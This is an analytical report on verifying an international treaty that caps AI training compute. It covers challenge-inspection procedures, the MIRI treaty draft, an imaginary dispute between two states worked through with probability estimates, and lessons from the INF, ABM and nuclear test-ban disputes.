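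The Security Council could compel even a state outside the agreement to accept an inspection, unless a permanent member vetoed it. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end the joint UN and OPCW team that was assigning blame for attacks in Syria. Even with strong Council backing and some good intelligence, UN inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s could never guarantee that Iraq had fully complied, according to *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria* (2021).

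No single body meets every criterion well, so dividing the work seems best. The secretariat would establish the facts, arbitrators would interpret the text, and a council would decide on the response. Governments could still ignore an inconvenient report, but they would have to do so openly.

### What the MIRI draft proposes

The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It site gives these powers to one council. Its 15 members are the five permanent members of the Security Council, without the veto they hold there, and ten elected states.

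Article X of the draft lets the council order a challenge inspection by majority vote if there is "credible information" about dangerous AI activity. The information can come from a government, a whistleblower or the new agency's own analysts. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the agency's demand. Until then, officials may watch the site and search anyone who leaves it, which would stop the operator from removing the chips but not from deleting the logs. Each party must accept up to 20 inspections a year.

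The 24-hour limit greatly improves on the older treaties, since a 130 MW site with H100s could do only about 3.5% of a 10^26 FLOP run in that time. But the article sets no deadline for the vote itself. It also requires both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspection team. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but a guilty state could reject one name after another unless those lists are binding. The article doesn't specify who approves the team on the accuser's side when the agency acts on its own information.

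The council would also judge the result. If it found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls protective actions. The draft requires "a majority" for such decisions but doesn't specify whether that means a majority of all 15 members or only of those present. Ten members are enough for a meeting, so if only those present count, six votes could be enough to rule against a country.

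Protective actions include sabotage by hackers and military attacks on data centres. The draft describes them as a last resort, to be used after measures such as sanctions except in emergencies. But a party may take them on "credible evidence", a standard hardly different from the "credible information" that justifies an inspection. The drafters believe that a missed run could kill everyone, which explains why they would accept more false alarms, but not why bombing a data centre should require nearly the same evidence as inspecting it.

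### Inspections that no government requests

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose removing the accuser altogether. Their proposal came out of a two-day research event organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which used a database of 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties almost always inspect each other. For example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years and monitored the trucks leaving it. Inspectors from an international organisation are about ten times as common in treaties with more parties.

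One proposal is for a new organisation for AI that would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. The rationale for the automatic trigger is that states don't request challenge inspections when the suspect has a powerful protector.

The precedent for protecting State A's satellites is better than they suggest. They report that every clause in their data that forbids interference with other states' satellites and sensors is in a treaty between two states, and that including one in a wider AI treaty would be new. But the test-ban treaty, which has 187 signatories, includes such a clause.

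Automatic triggers would make the decision to inspect more impartial, because a weak state wouldn't have to accuse a strong one and State A couldn't overlook a friend's suspicious data centre. State B would also find it harder to dismiss an inspection as a political attack. But governments would argue over how to set the triggers instead, and an ally could still protect the inspected state later, when inspectors ask to enter or the council votes on their report. Syria refused access to two sites that the OPCW's council had ordered inspectors to visit, and North Korea kept inspectors out even though the IAEA had based its request partly on its own samples.

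Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how to set the triggers, which largely determines the number of false alarms. At the error rate of the power detector described earlier, 200 innocent data centres would produce about 73 false alarms a year. That is more than three times the number of inspections the MIRI draft allows, and legal training would also set off the detector. Because a training run lasts for weeks, the trigger could require two flagged days in the same week. If errors on different days were independent, false alarms would then fall to about one every four or five years. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a site whose ordinary work resembled training would raise the alarm day after day. Inspectors would have to visit such a site once, learn its normal pattern and adjust the trigger.

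Espionage is harder to prevent. The monitoring network would hold detailed information about each country's computing, which would make it a target for spies. A government could also cause an anomaly at a rival's site to get inspectors inside, for instance by tampering with the meters or sending the site a burst of unusual work. The older treaties discourage abuse by making a state pay for a frivolous request, but when an inspection is triggered automatically, there is no requesting state to charge.

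Staffing is also a problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An agency that couldn't match AI company salaries might have to borrow experts from governments or companies that compete with the ones under inspection.

In a safer version, an anomaly would first trigger a question to State B. If it didn't answer adequately within 48 hours, or if a different kind of evidence pointed to the same site, inspectors would go there to count the chips unless three quarters of the council objected. Reading the job logs would expose far more about State B's work, so it would need a vote in favour.

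## A worked dispute from first suspicion to verdict

Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to other researchers to work out what should trigger a response to a violation and how the parties to an AI agreement would resolve disputes. An imaginary case makes these questions easier to answer. The reference agreement has two rules and no procedure, so the case uses the 51-member council and the deadlines from the test-ban treaty.

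### Three clues that don't quite fit together

In January, inspectors count the chips in State B's data centres and find 20,000 fewer than its records show. On 20 August, a company in State B releases a model that is much better than State A expected. On 4 September, a satellite photographs a new, undeclared site in State B, where fans are spinning on the cooling units. State A's analysts estimate that the computing equipment there draws about 130 MW.

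The clues don't support the story State A's ministers will be tempted to tell, in which State B hid the missing chips in this building and used them to train the new model. A draw of 130 MW implies about 100,000 H100s, but the 20,000 missing chips would need only 26 MW. Earlier satellite images also suggest that the site started up around 1 September, after the company had released the model.

The other 80,000 chips could have come from State B's declared data centres if it moved them after the January count. State B could also have made them itself or bought them from smugglers without recording them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. They expect researchers could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, easily enough to fill this building. The building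 may also contain no AI chips.

State A's analysts treat the clues as independent and put the chance that State B is hiding a run at 45%. State B can object that neither the missing chips nor the August model shows what this building is for. With power use as the only clue, the estimate would be 9%. State A can reply that a government with missing chips and an unexplained model is more likely to be hiding a run, wherever the building's chips came from. That is reasonable, but the 45% is the chance of a hidden run anywhere in State B. A hidden run in this building, which is all an inspection here could find, is less likely.

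### The first two weeks

Suppose there is a forbidden run at the site. It began on 1 September, which is day 0, and needs 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. State A doesn't know any of this. On 6 September it writes privately to State B:

> A site at the attached coordinates appears to draw about 130 MW, and your declaration does not list it. What is it for? Please ask the operator to keep all job logs and power records.

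State B takes the full 48 hours it is allowed and answers on 8 September that the site is "a commercial facility" and that State B "complies fully with the agreement". It doesn't mention the logs. The next day, day 8, State A asks the council for an inspection.

The treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023) sets the timetable from here. The Director-General must acknowledge the request within two hours, pass it to State B within six and tell all the other parties within 24. State B then has 72 hours to explain itself, until 12 September. The council must vote by 13 September. Both governments may join the debate but not the vote. If at least 30 members approve, inspectors must reach State B's border by 15 September, which is day 14. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, they must be able to get from the border to any inspection area within 24 hours, so they might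 not see the building until day 15.

Other procedures would produce different dates:

| Procedure | What happens, and when | Share of the run completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 MIRI draft | Inspectors enter on day 11, if the council agrees at once | 38% |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Inspectors enter by about day 13 | 45% |
| Test-ban treaty | Inspectors reach the border on day 14 and the site by day 15 | 48% to 52% |
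| Biological weapons hearings | The hearing opens on about day 65 | All, five weeks earlier |
| An inquiry as slow as that of 1997 | Experts report on day 80 | All, 51 days earlier |

The first row comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. Once the council calls for an inspection, the state has 24 hours to open the site. But the council decides by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto the inspection if it were the accused.

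All of these procedures would be too slow if the site had better chips. With Google's projected 2028 chips, a run there would finish on day 10, before the test-ban council had to vote. State A's request to preserve the logs may therefore matter more than when inspectors arrive.

### How State B's answer changes the estimate

State B can use its 72 hours to give an explanation that others can check, or it can refuse to say more. Suppose the likelihood ratio is 0.1 for a checkable explanation and 2 for a refusal. State A's estimate of 45% corresponds to odds of about 0.82, so:

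after a checkable explanation: 0.82 × 0.1 ≈ 0.08, or about 7.5%

after a refusal: 0.82 × 2 = 1.64, or about 62%

A refusal raises the estimate only moderately because innocent states also refuse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives an example from the 1990s, when American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the biological weapons ban because they feared losing trade secrets. The following invented figures would produce both ratios:

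| State B's response | Out of 100 guilty states | Out of 100 innocent states | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable explanation | 5 | 50 | 0.1 |
| Vague answer | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Refusal | 90 | 45 | 2 |

If State B explains, State A will say that an estimate of 7.5% is too low. A government that plans a hidden run for months has time to prepare a cover story, so perhaps 25 of every 100 guilty states could produce a convincing one. The ratio would then be 0.5 and the estimate 29%, still above the 25% that justified an inspection in the earlier example. But if 25 of every 100 guilty states explain, at most 75 refuse. A refusal would then have a ratio of at most 1.7 and raise the estimate to at most 58%.

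If State B refuses, it will argue that 62% is too high because its data centres hold military work and foreign customers' data, so perhaps 75 in 100 innocent states would refuse. That lowers the ratio to 1.2 and the estimate to 49%. But then at most 25 in 100 innocent states would explain, so an explanation would have a ratio of at least 0.2 and could not lower the estimate below 14%.

So when either government argues for a favourable figure on one answer, it weakens its own position on the other. This is a good reason to discuss the figures before a dispute, when neither government knows which answer it will have to argue about.

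They will also disagree about the starting point. If a single business expansion could have caused all three clues, State A should start from 14% instead of 45%. An explanation would then lower the estimate to about 2%, and a refusal would raise it to just under 25%, very close to the level that justifies an inspection. From either starting point, a refusal leaves State A well short of the 90% needed for a finding of violation.

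### An innocent site

In the first ending, State B explains everything on 12 September. The site is a Bitcoin mine, whose chips can do only one kind of calculation and are useless for training. State B names the operator, identifies the account that receives the mine's bitcoins and invites visitors to open any machine. It says the 20,000 missing chips failed last year and are in a warehouse. It also gives State A a technical description of how the company trained its new model with less computation than State A had assumed.

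State A now puts the chance of a hidden run at about 7.5%. This is no longer high enough to justify an inspection, so State A withdraws its request, as the treaty allows. The estimate is still above the 5% that justified asking questions, so State A accepts the invitation to visit.

The visit provides the decisive evidence. Bitcoin payments are public, so State A could already compare the account's income with what a 130 MW mine should earn. But State B could have used another mine's account, and only opening the machines can rule that out. The visitors also check the serial numbers of the broken chips, and one of State A's laboratories tries out the company's training method.

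State B needs all three explanations. If it had proved only that the site was a mine, the missing chips and the model would still have left State A with an estimate of 14%. Once all three checks succeed, State A's estimate falls back to near its original 2%.

The closest historical case is the Kara Sea tremor of 1997, which looked like a nuclear test until seismologists located it far from the test site. The council should record that it has found no violation. State A shouldn't be penalised, since its request was neither frivolous nor abusive, but it should tell every government that received the request that the suspicion was mistaken. State B should keep better records of its scrap. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken chips count as working until officials certify their destruction, and that rule would have prevented the January gap.

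### A quarrel over what counts as one run

In the second ending, State B refuses to explain, the council approves the inspection, and inspectors reach the site on 16 September. They find 100,000 H100s, 80,000 of which State B moved from declared data centres over the summer. The other 20,000 are the missing chips, which were on lorries during the January count. Every chip is in State B's books, although many are listed at the wrong address. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have required 14 days' notice of each move and an updated register every 90 days, but the reference agreement sets no such deadlines.

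The job logs show that in the spring the company used 7 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train the model it released in August. On 1 September it began training that model further at the new site, using another 4 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Three quarters of that went on generating the model's attempts at its tasks. The reinforcement learning took less than 12 days, so it ended before the inspectors crossed the border.

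Both governments accept these figures. State B has broken the agreement only if the two stages count as one run and the model's attempts count as training, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26.

This resembles the zero-yield dispute, in which governments disagree about what counts as a nuclear explosion. The decisive evidence is the agreement's wording and any record of what the negotiators meant by it, so more inspection wouldn't help. Arbitrators might look at other draft agreements, but these may not give a clear answer. Scher and colleagues define post-training as a separate training run, which favours State B. But they also set a separate limit for post-training, a tenth of their main limit, and the reference agreement has no second limit.

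There is also no accepted limit to fall back on. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that set one. Two would forbid a single run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the other two would require a licence for it.

The fairest finding is that nobody has established a violation. The arbitrators should decide how to count future runs, and State B should correct its addresses and accept monitoring of any further training of this model. State A will object that State B keeps a model that would be illegal under the new interpretation. That is a drawback, but it seems better than punishing a government for breaking an unclear rule. In future, a party unsure whether a run is allowed could ask the arbitrators before starting it. If State B had asked and then ignored the answer, the council should have treated the run as a violation.

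### A confirmed violation

In the third ending, the council again approves the inspection, and State B lets the inspectors in because its government doesn't know what the company has been doing. The inspectors test servers at random to check that the hardware is real, and find about 100,000 H100s. The serial numbers of 20,000 match the missing chips, and the other 80,000 do not appear in any declaration. By the evening of 16 September, the inspectors have established that State B broke the rule on declaring chips.

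Proving that it broke the rule on training is harder. On day 15 the run has used only about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the reference agreement allows undeclared runs up to 10^26. If inspectors stop the run before it passes that limit, they have to show that the company planned to exceed it. The best evidence is the job's settings, which specify how long the training should continue. Inspectors can also talk to the staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors should be able to question employees about their work as well as examine the hardware.

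Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a party to report a large run before it starts, with an estimate of its total FLOP. The reference agreement needs a similar rule. Without one, the council could find a clear violation over the chips but might have to leave the training charge unresolved.

The closest case is the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty restricted where each side could build large early-warning radars, so the United States could object while this one was still unfinished. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but later admitted the violation. Under the chip rule, inspectors likewise don't have to wait for the run to finish.

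State B should stop the run, declare the chips and put them under permanent monitoring. It also has to hand over or seal the saved copies of the half-trained model. Otherwise the company could wait a month, start a "new" run from those copies and finish the training without either run exceeding the limit.

Penalties can wait until State B has had a chance to comply. Under the test-ban treaty, the parties may suspend a state's rights if it fails to correct a problem by a set date, and may recommend collective measures if its violation could damage the treaty's purpose. If State B's government had run the site itself or lied to the inspectors, some of these steps would be justified at once. A military attack would still be unjustified because the run has already stopped.

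The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state that attacks or sabotages another's data centre to publish the conditions under which it will stop. This safeguard would also be useful for milder penalties. If the council attached such conditions to sanctions, State B would know what it had to do to get the sanctions lifted.

### No answer

In the last ending, State B refuses to explain and the vote fails. Twenty-seven members support the inspection, four oppose it and the rest abstain. Thirty votes were needed, so preparations stop and the council takes no further action on the request. If there is a run, it finishes on 30 September. The site keeps drawing 130 MW afterwards, perhaps because the chips are serving the finished model or because they were serving a chatbot all along.

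Nobody outside State B has the decisive evidence. State A estimates a 62% chance of a hidden run, while a more sceptical government that started from 14% would put it at about 25%. The closest case is the pair of signals recorded near Lop Nur in 2020, which seismologists could neither confirm nor rule out as a nuclear test. The council should record the allegation as unresolved and list the few facts that everyone accepts: the site draws about 130 MW, State B has not declared it, and State B has refused to explain it. The council should not describe the result as a finding of compliance, because nobody has looked inside the site.

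A proportionate response would reduce the uncertainty without punishing State B. At 62%, State A is below the 75% that would justify even a reversible penalty in the earlier example. It can keep watching the site and make a new request if it learns more. It can also ask State B to limit the speed of the connections between its chips. Scher and Thiergart think this is a promising way to allow inference while blocking large training runs and could probably work with existing technology, though they warn of numerous drawbacks. State B could also start sending hashes of the site's network traffic, as Cankaya and colleagues propose. Neither measure would reveal what happened in September. But an innocent State B would find them easier to accept than a full inspection, so refusing them would be stronger evidence against it.

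Insiders may still reveal the truth later. Scher and colleagues would encourage them to come forward by cancelling any contract that forbids them to report violations and by offering them and their families asylum. Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblowers can also expose a run spread over many small sites, which inspectors would struggle to find.

If State B publishes the model, its file may also contain evidence. In February 2026, an American official predicted that DeepSeek would remove any technical signs that it had used American chips, according to The Straits Times. Unemployment Labs nevertheless found such signs in models that DeepSeek published later, and confirmed the match for one of them on a physical chip. Similar signs could show that State B used a type of chip it had never declared, but not where or when it trained the model.

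### Test-ban and AI disputes side by side

Daley's War on the Rocks article uses work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to explain why some weapons are easier to verify than others. A missile silo is large, fixed and distinctive. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, often in a building full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley places AI computing between the two because a big cluster is as easy to spot as a factory but can do permitted and forbidden work on the same chips.

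The comparison with nuclear tests is similarly mixed. State A has more time to act while a training run is under way, but the signals it can see from outside are less specific:

| | Suspected nuclear test | Suspected training run |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Ground vibrations that fade quickly but cross borders | Power use and heat that last for weeks; the clearest signs of training stay inside the site |
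| Threshold | Any nuclear explosion is forbidden, but the treaty's network can identify one only from about 500 tonnes | Undeclared runs above 10^26 FLOP are forbidden, but satellites become unreliable for sites below about 10 MW |
| Innocent causes | Earthquakes, mining blasts, other chemical explosions | Inference, smaller legal runs, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mines, smelters |
| Residue | Radioactive gas, half of which decays in 5 to 35 days depending on the type | Chips until someone moves them, logs until someone deletes them, published models indefinitely |
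| Time available | None to stop the test; weeks to months to collect gas | 10 to 29 days to stop a run at a 130 MW site, depending on the chips |
| Judge | The treaty's council once the treaty is in force; until then, each government for itself | Nobody yet; proposals range from a council of two states to one of 15 |

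## How unresolved allegations weaken an agreement

If the council can neither clear State B nor find it guilty, State A is left with an allegation that it believes and can't prove. Such doubts might destroy an agreement that nobody has broken. The argument has four steps:

1. **Doubt persists.** Some allegations never get an answer that both sides accept.
2. **Each side insures itself.** It prepares for the chance that the other is cheating, for example by keeping chips in reserve.
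3. **The insurance looks like cheating.** The other side sees the preparations and can't tell whether they are defensive.
4. **Support falls.** Politicians ask why their country should keep a promise that its rival seems to be breaking.

The insurance also creates new ambiguous events, so the process can feed itself.

Doubt doesn't always persist. Experts settled the main question about the Kara Sea tremor within months, whereas the Lop Nur signals remain unexplained.

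There is good evidence that states protect themselves against cheating by others. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*, the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk strengthened the Reagan administration's case for building its own missile defences. But American officials were sure that the radar was a violation, and a government that was unsure would presumably spend less on protecting itself.

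State A can insure itself against a hidden training run by adding satellites, which wouldn't look like cheating, but keeping an undeclared reserve of chips would itself be a violation. The reference agreement also lets State A insure itself with a large run of its own, as long as it declares the run and accepts monitoring. A treaty that caps all runs, like the MIRI draft, doesn't allow this, so a worried state might secretly prepare to break the cap.

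Doubt can reduce political support. The 1974 treaty on the size of underground tests stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*. Writing in War on the Rocks, Daley expects something similar with AI, where domestic opponents could use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance. Yet doubt only delayed the 1974 treaty, since both governments had promised to respect its limit in the meantime.

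### After detection

Proof of a violation would not necessarily save the agreement either. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US government's arms control agency, made this point in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". The article grew out of his 1960 RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, which argued that the risk of detection deters a violator only if the consequences would outweigh the gain.

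Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*, summarises why Iklé expected a detected violation to have weak consequences. People around the world soon forget the violation. The injured government may have other plans with the violator that it doesn't want to jeopardise. Iklé described the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because if the injured government only restores the military balance that existed before the agreement, the violator is no worse off than if it had never signed.

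The deterrence formula used earlier for inspections gives the same result. If the penalty is zero, the chance of detection would have to exceed 100% to deter cheating, so no inspection system is good enough. Iklé therefore wanted responses that left the violator worse off. But these require the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and the violator may doubt that it will do so.

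Roberts notes that governments have since created commissions, inspectorates and better-targeted sanctions. But most treaties now have many parties, and a violation may threaten only a few of them. Middle Eastern states, for example, showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations. A hidden training run in State B might alarm State A but hardly concern a country that hopes to rent State B's models.

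### Cooperation with unreliable signals

Economists have studied how partners can cooperate when they can't see whether the others are cheating. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members have promised to restrict production to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others produce. A low price could mean that somebody cheated or that customers bought less. In the model, whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the firms compete freely for a fixed time and then go back to cooperating.

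For an AI agreement, suppose the parties review compliance every quarter and each review has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the reviews are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 reviews, or five years, is:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

An agreement that ended at the first alarm would probably not last five years, even if everybody was honest. Ignoring every alarm would keep the agreement in place, but parties could then cheat without consequence.

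The table shows the choices in between, if cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 55%. The last column gives the largest one-off gain from cheating that each response would deter, measured in quarters of normal cooperation:

| Response to an alarm | Time suspended if nobody cheats | Gain it can deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 |
| Suspend the agreement for a quarter | 5% | 0.5 |
| Suspend it for a year | 17% | 1.7 |
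| Suspend it for two years | 29% | 2.9 |
| End it | All the time after the first alarm | 10 |

If the suspension is long enough, nobody cheats, so everyone can infer that every alarm is false. They still have to suspend the agreement after each alarm, because otherwise the threat of suspension would not deter cheating. A breakdown in cooperation is therefore not evidence that anyone cheated.

Unlike the firms in this model, states can investigate an alarm before responding, which should reduce the harm from false alarms. But their responses are harder to reverse than a price war, which can end on a fixed date. A missile built or a model trained while an agreement is suspended will still exist when the suspension ends.

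### The end of the INF Treaty

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km and destroyed more than 2,600 of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes how the treaty ended. The United States raised concerns with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014, without naming the missile or publishing its evidence. Russia denied the charge. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute.

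In late 2017 the United States identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was less than 480 km.

The American case that Russia had violated the INF Treaty depended on combining two kinds of test. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018) explains that the treaty allowed flights of more than 500 km from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was intended for launch from ships or aircraft. Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then under 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could pass as legal on its own, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range. If a state split a training run into two parts that each looked legal, its accuser would likewise have to combine evidence from both to show a violation.

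In December 2017 the United States imposed economic measures on organisations that had worked on the missile and began research, within the treaty's limits, on a similar missile of its own. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty.

In January 2019, Russia made a last offer to display the 9M729 and demonstrate that it could not reach the forbidden range, if the United States demonstrated that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States insisted that Russia destroy the missile. It had good evidential grounds for refusing the demonstration, because a long-range missile can also make a short flight.

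On 23 January Russia held a display for journalists and foreign officers, which the United States and its NATO allies did not attend. The War Zone's *Russia shows off parts of its controversial cruise missile system* (2019) reports that the visitors saw a launcher and two canisters but no missile. A Russian general said the 9M729 had a shorter range than an older, legal missile and was longer only because of its larger warhead and new guidance system. But the canister was almost as big as a Soviet missile that the treaty had banned, so it could have held a weapon with a much longer range.

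The United States suspended its participation on 2 February 2019 and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its participation the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August, five years after the public accusation.

This resembles the erosion argument, including the American research and the Russian counter-accusation about Romania. But the United States left because it considered the violation proven and could not get Russia to correct it, not because it was in doubt. That is closer to Iklé's problem. Both governments may also have had other reasons to let the treaty go. In Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), the arms control expert Michael Krepon guesses that Russia's generals wanted back the missiles that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had given up. He thinks the dispute let both sides share the blame. He calls this speculative, but a state that wants to leave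 an agreement would have no reason to resolve an allegation.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar ended differently. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 750 km from the nearest border and looked out over some 4,000 km of Soviet territory. Krepon cites two former Soviet negotiators who wrote that the site was chosen mainly for economic reasons. A legal site in the far north would have had terrible weather and nothing to support construction. The radar violated the treaty, but it was probably less threatening than many Americans thought.

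The Soviet Union defended its Krasnoyarsk radar as a space-tracking station and complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. A Soviet policy paper of November 1987, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* (from the National Security Archive), suggested pausing work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States took similar steps in Britain. It proposed dismantling the radar's equipment as a last resort, if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years.

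The United States stayed in the treaty but refused a pause. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) called the radar a "clear violation" and ruled out any new agreement on strategic weapons while the radar stood. Meanwhile, American diplomats discussed ways for the Soviet Union to back down without humiliation. One idea in the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* was to replace the radar with a space facility.

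Gorbachev promised in September 1989 to take the radar down without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Shevardnadze had signed the 1987 paper, but he implied that the military had misled the country's leaders. Dismantling had begun by May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990). The two countries signed a treaty reducing strategic weapons in 1991. The ABM Treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences.

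The most important difference from the INF case is probably that the Soviet Union wanted something it could get only by correcting the violation. The radar was also unfinished and 30 storeys high, so giving it up was only a small military loss and everyone could see it come down. Russia, by contrast, had already deployed several battalions of the 9M729, in canisters that hid what was inside. Two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most, but State A would do well to combine its threats with an offer of something in return for correcting a violation.

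### Accusations and the return of nuclear testing

The American debate about nuclear testing shows how allegations can have effects beyond the original dispute. After the false alarm of 1997, the Arms Control Association's *Testing the CTB Regime* warned that false accusations would damage the credibility of American intelligence, which the United States would need if it ever detected a real test. In 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it.

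On 30 October 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, he said that Russia and China were testing without talking about it and that he did not want the United States to be the only country that didn't test. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that he gave the order to the Department of War, which doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that some people thought he meant missile tests.

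Other governments reacted anyway. Osugi notes that Russia's defence minister proposed preparing for tests. Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and have a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge.

The formal accusation against China came three months later. According to Liang, DiNanno mentioned Trump's order immediately before making the accusation, which gave China some reason to call it a pretext. Earlier American suspicions may have prompted the order, but the accusation came too late to have done so. The same allegation can support opposite policies. It gave supporters of testing a more specific argument, and Washington also used it to call for a broader arms control treaty.

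The United States announced its September 2026 experiment on detecting muffled explosions the same day and described it as non-nuclear (NNSA, 2026). KTNV's *Nevada test site experiment develops tools to counter 'decoupled' nuclear blasts* quotes NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, describing "a clear message" that America would "never be outmatched". A similar but unannounced explosion in a tunnel at Lop Nur, China's test site, would surely have alarmed American analysts. Even an experiment meant to reduce doubt can therefore look like a violation, and announcing it promptly is an easy way to prevent that.

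The accusations have made nuclear testing easier to defend, but they have not yet ended the moratorium. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pushing for the two countries to visit each other's nuclear sites. But on 15 November the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov said that Russia would answer any American test in proportion and that it was "too optimistic" to rule out new tests, according to *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (Comănescu, 2026). Four days later the United States, Russia and China agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks, but according to the Arabic news site Elbalad, they set no timetable for binding negotiations. As of December 2026, no American nuclear explosion appears to have followed Trump's order.

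### Can an agreement live with doubt?

Some doubt is harmless if a party could gain little by cheating undetected. In 1997, for example, the Arms Control Association argued that very small nuclear tests would not threaten American security, because they would not give nuclear powers confidence in new designs for larger weapons or help other countries build a first bomb. During the Cold War, American officials similarly distinguished militarily significant cheating from cheating that mainly showed bad faith.

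An agreement can survive minor cheating, but governments may decide to end it anyway, as the INF case shows. James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in 2017 that the Russian violation would not bring a "significant military advantage", but he also warned that it could erode the foundations of all arms control if Russia got away with it.

In AI, the gain from cheating depends on how much computation a state can hide and on what the others may do in response. The parties could probably tolerate doubt about 2,000 H100s, which are too slow to be much use for a forbidden run. Doubt about a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP would be harder to tolerate. If a treaty capped everyone else at 10^26, they could catch up only through better training methods. This would take about a year at the tenfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI considers most likely, about two years at threefold, and about seven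 months at fiftyfold.

The reference agreement has no cap, so State A could respond with a declared run of the same size. With 100,000 H100s, the run would take about 290 days. State B's advantage would then be mainly its head start, which State A could shorten by keeping enough chips available.

The argument for tolerating doubt assumes that State B's lead would be temporary. Nobody knows whether such a lead could become permanent, but if it could, a single undetected run could decide the competition. Nuclear specialists could draw on decades of weapon design to judge how useful a 100-tonne test was, but AI developers can't yet reliably predict what a much larger training run will produce. The argument therefore works for small hidden runs but is much weaker for large ones.

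### Keeping doubt from spreading

Graduated responses reduce the damage from false alarms. Suppose the parties suspend the agreement for a year only if a second, independent check also raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate per review falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 reviews falls from 64% to about 5%. Honest parties spend 1% of the time under suspension instead of 17%. The two checks together catch a cheat only about 30% of the time, so deterrence also weakens, but only from 1.7 quarters to 1.2. The numbers would be worse if both checks could fail for the same reason. Milder steps also don't always work, since Russia kept its missile despite the reversible measures the United States took in 2017.

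Interim monitoring is more promising for data centres than it was for the radar. The United States rejected a pause at Krasnoyarsk because the building itself was illegal, whereas an idle data centre can't train anything. If State B lets State A monitor the disputed site while the case is open, State A has less reason to protect itself against a possible violation. The agreement should make clear that accepting monitoring is not an admission of guilt, because otherwise an innocent state would have a reason to refuse it.

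Scheduled reviews would give the parties a set time and place to discuss old allegations, so that these don't come up in every other negotiation. The ABM Treaty's reviews were five years apart, which is far too slow for AI. Reviews every six months might be suitable. A review should reopen a case only if there is new evidence, because repeatedly testing the same weak evidence would create more chances for error.

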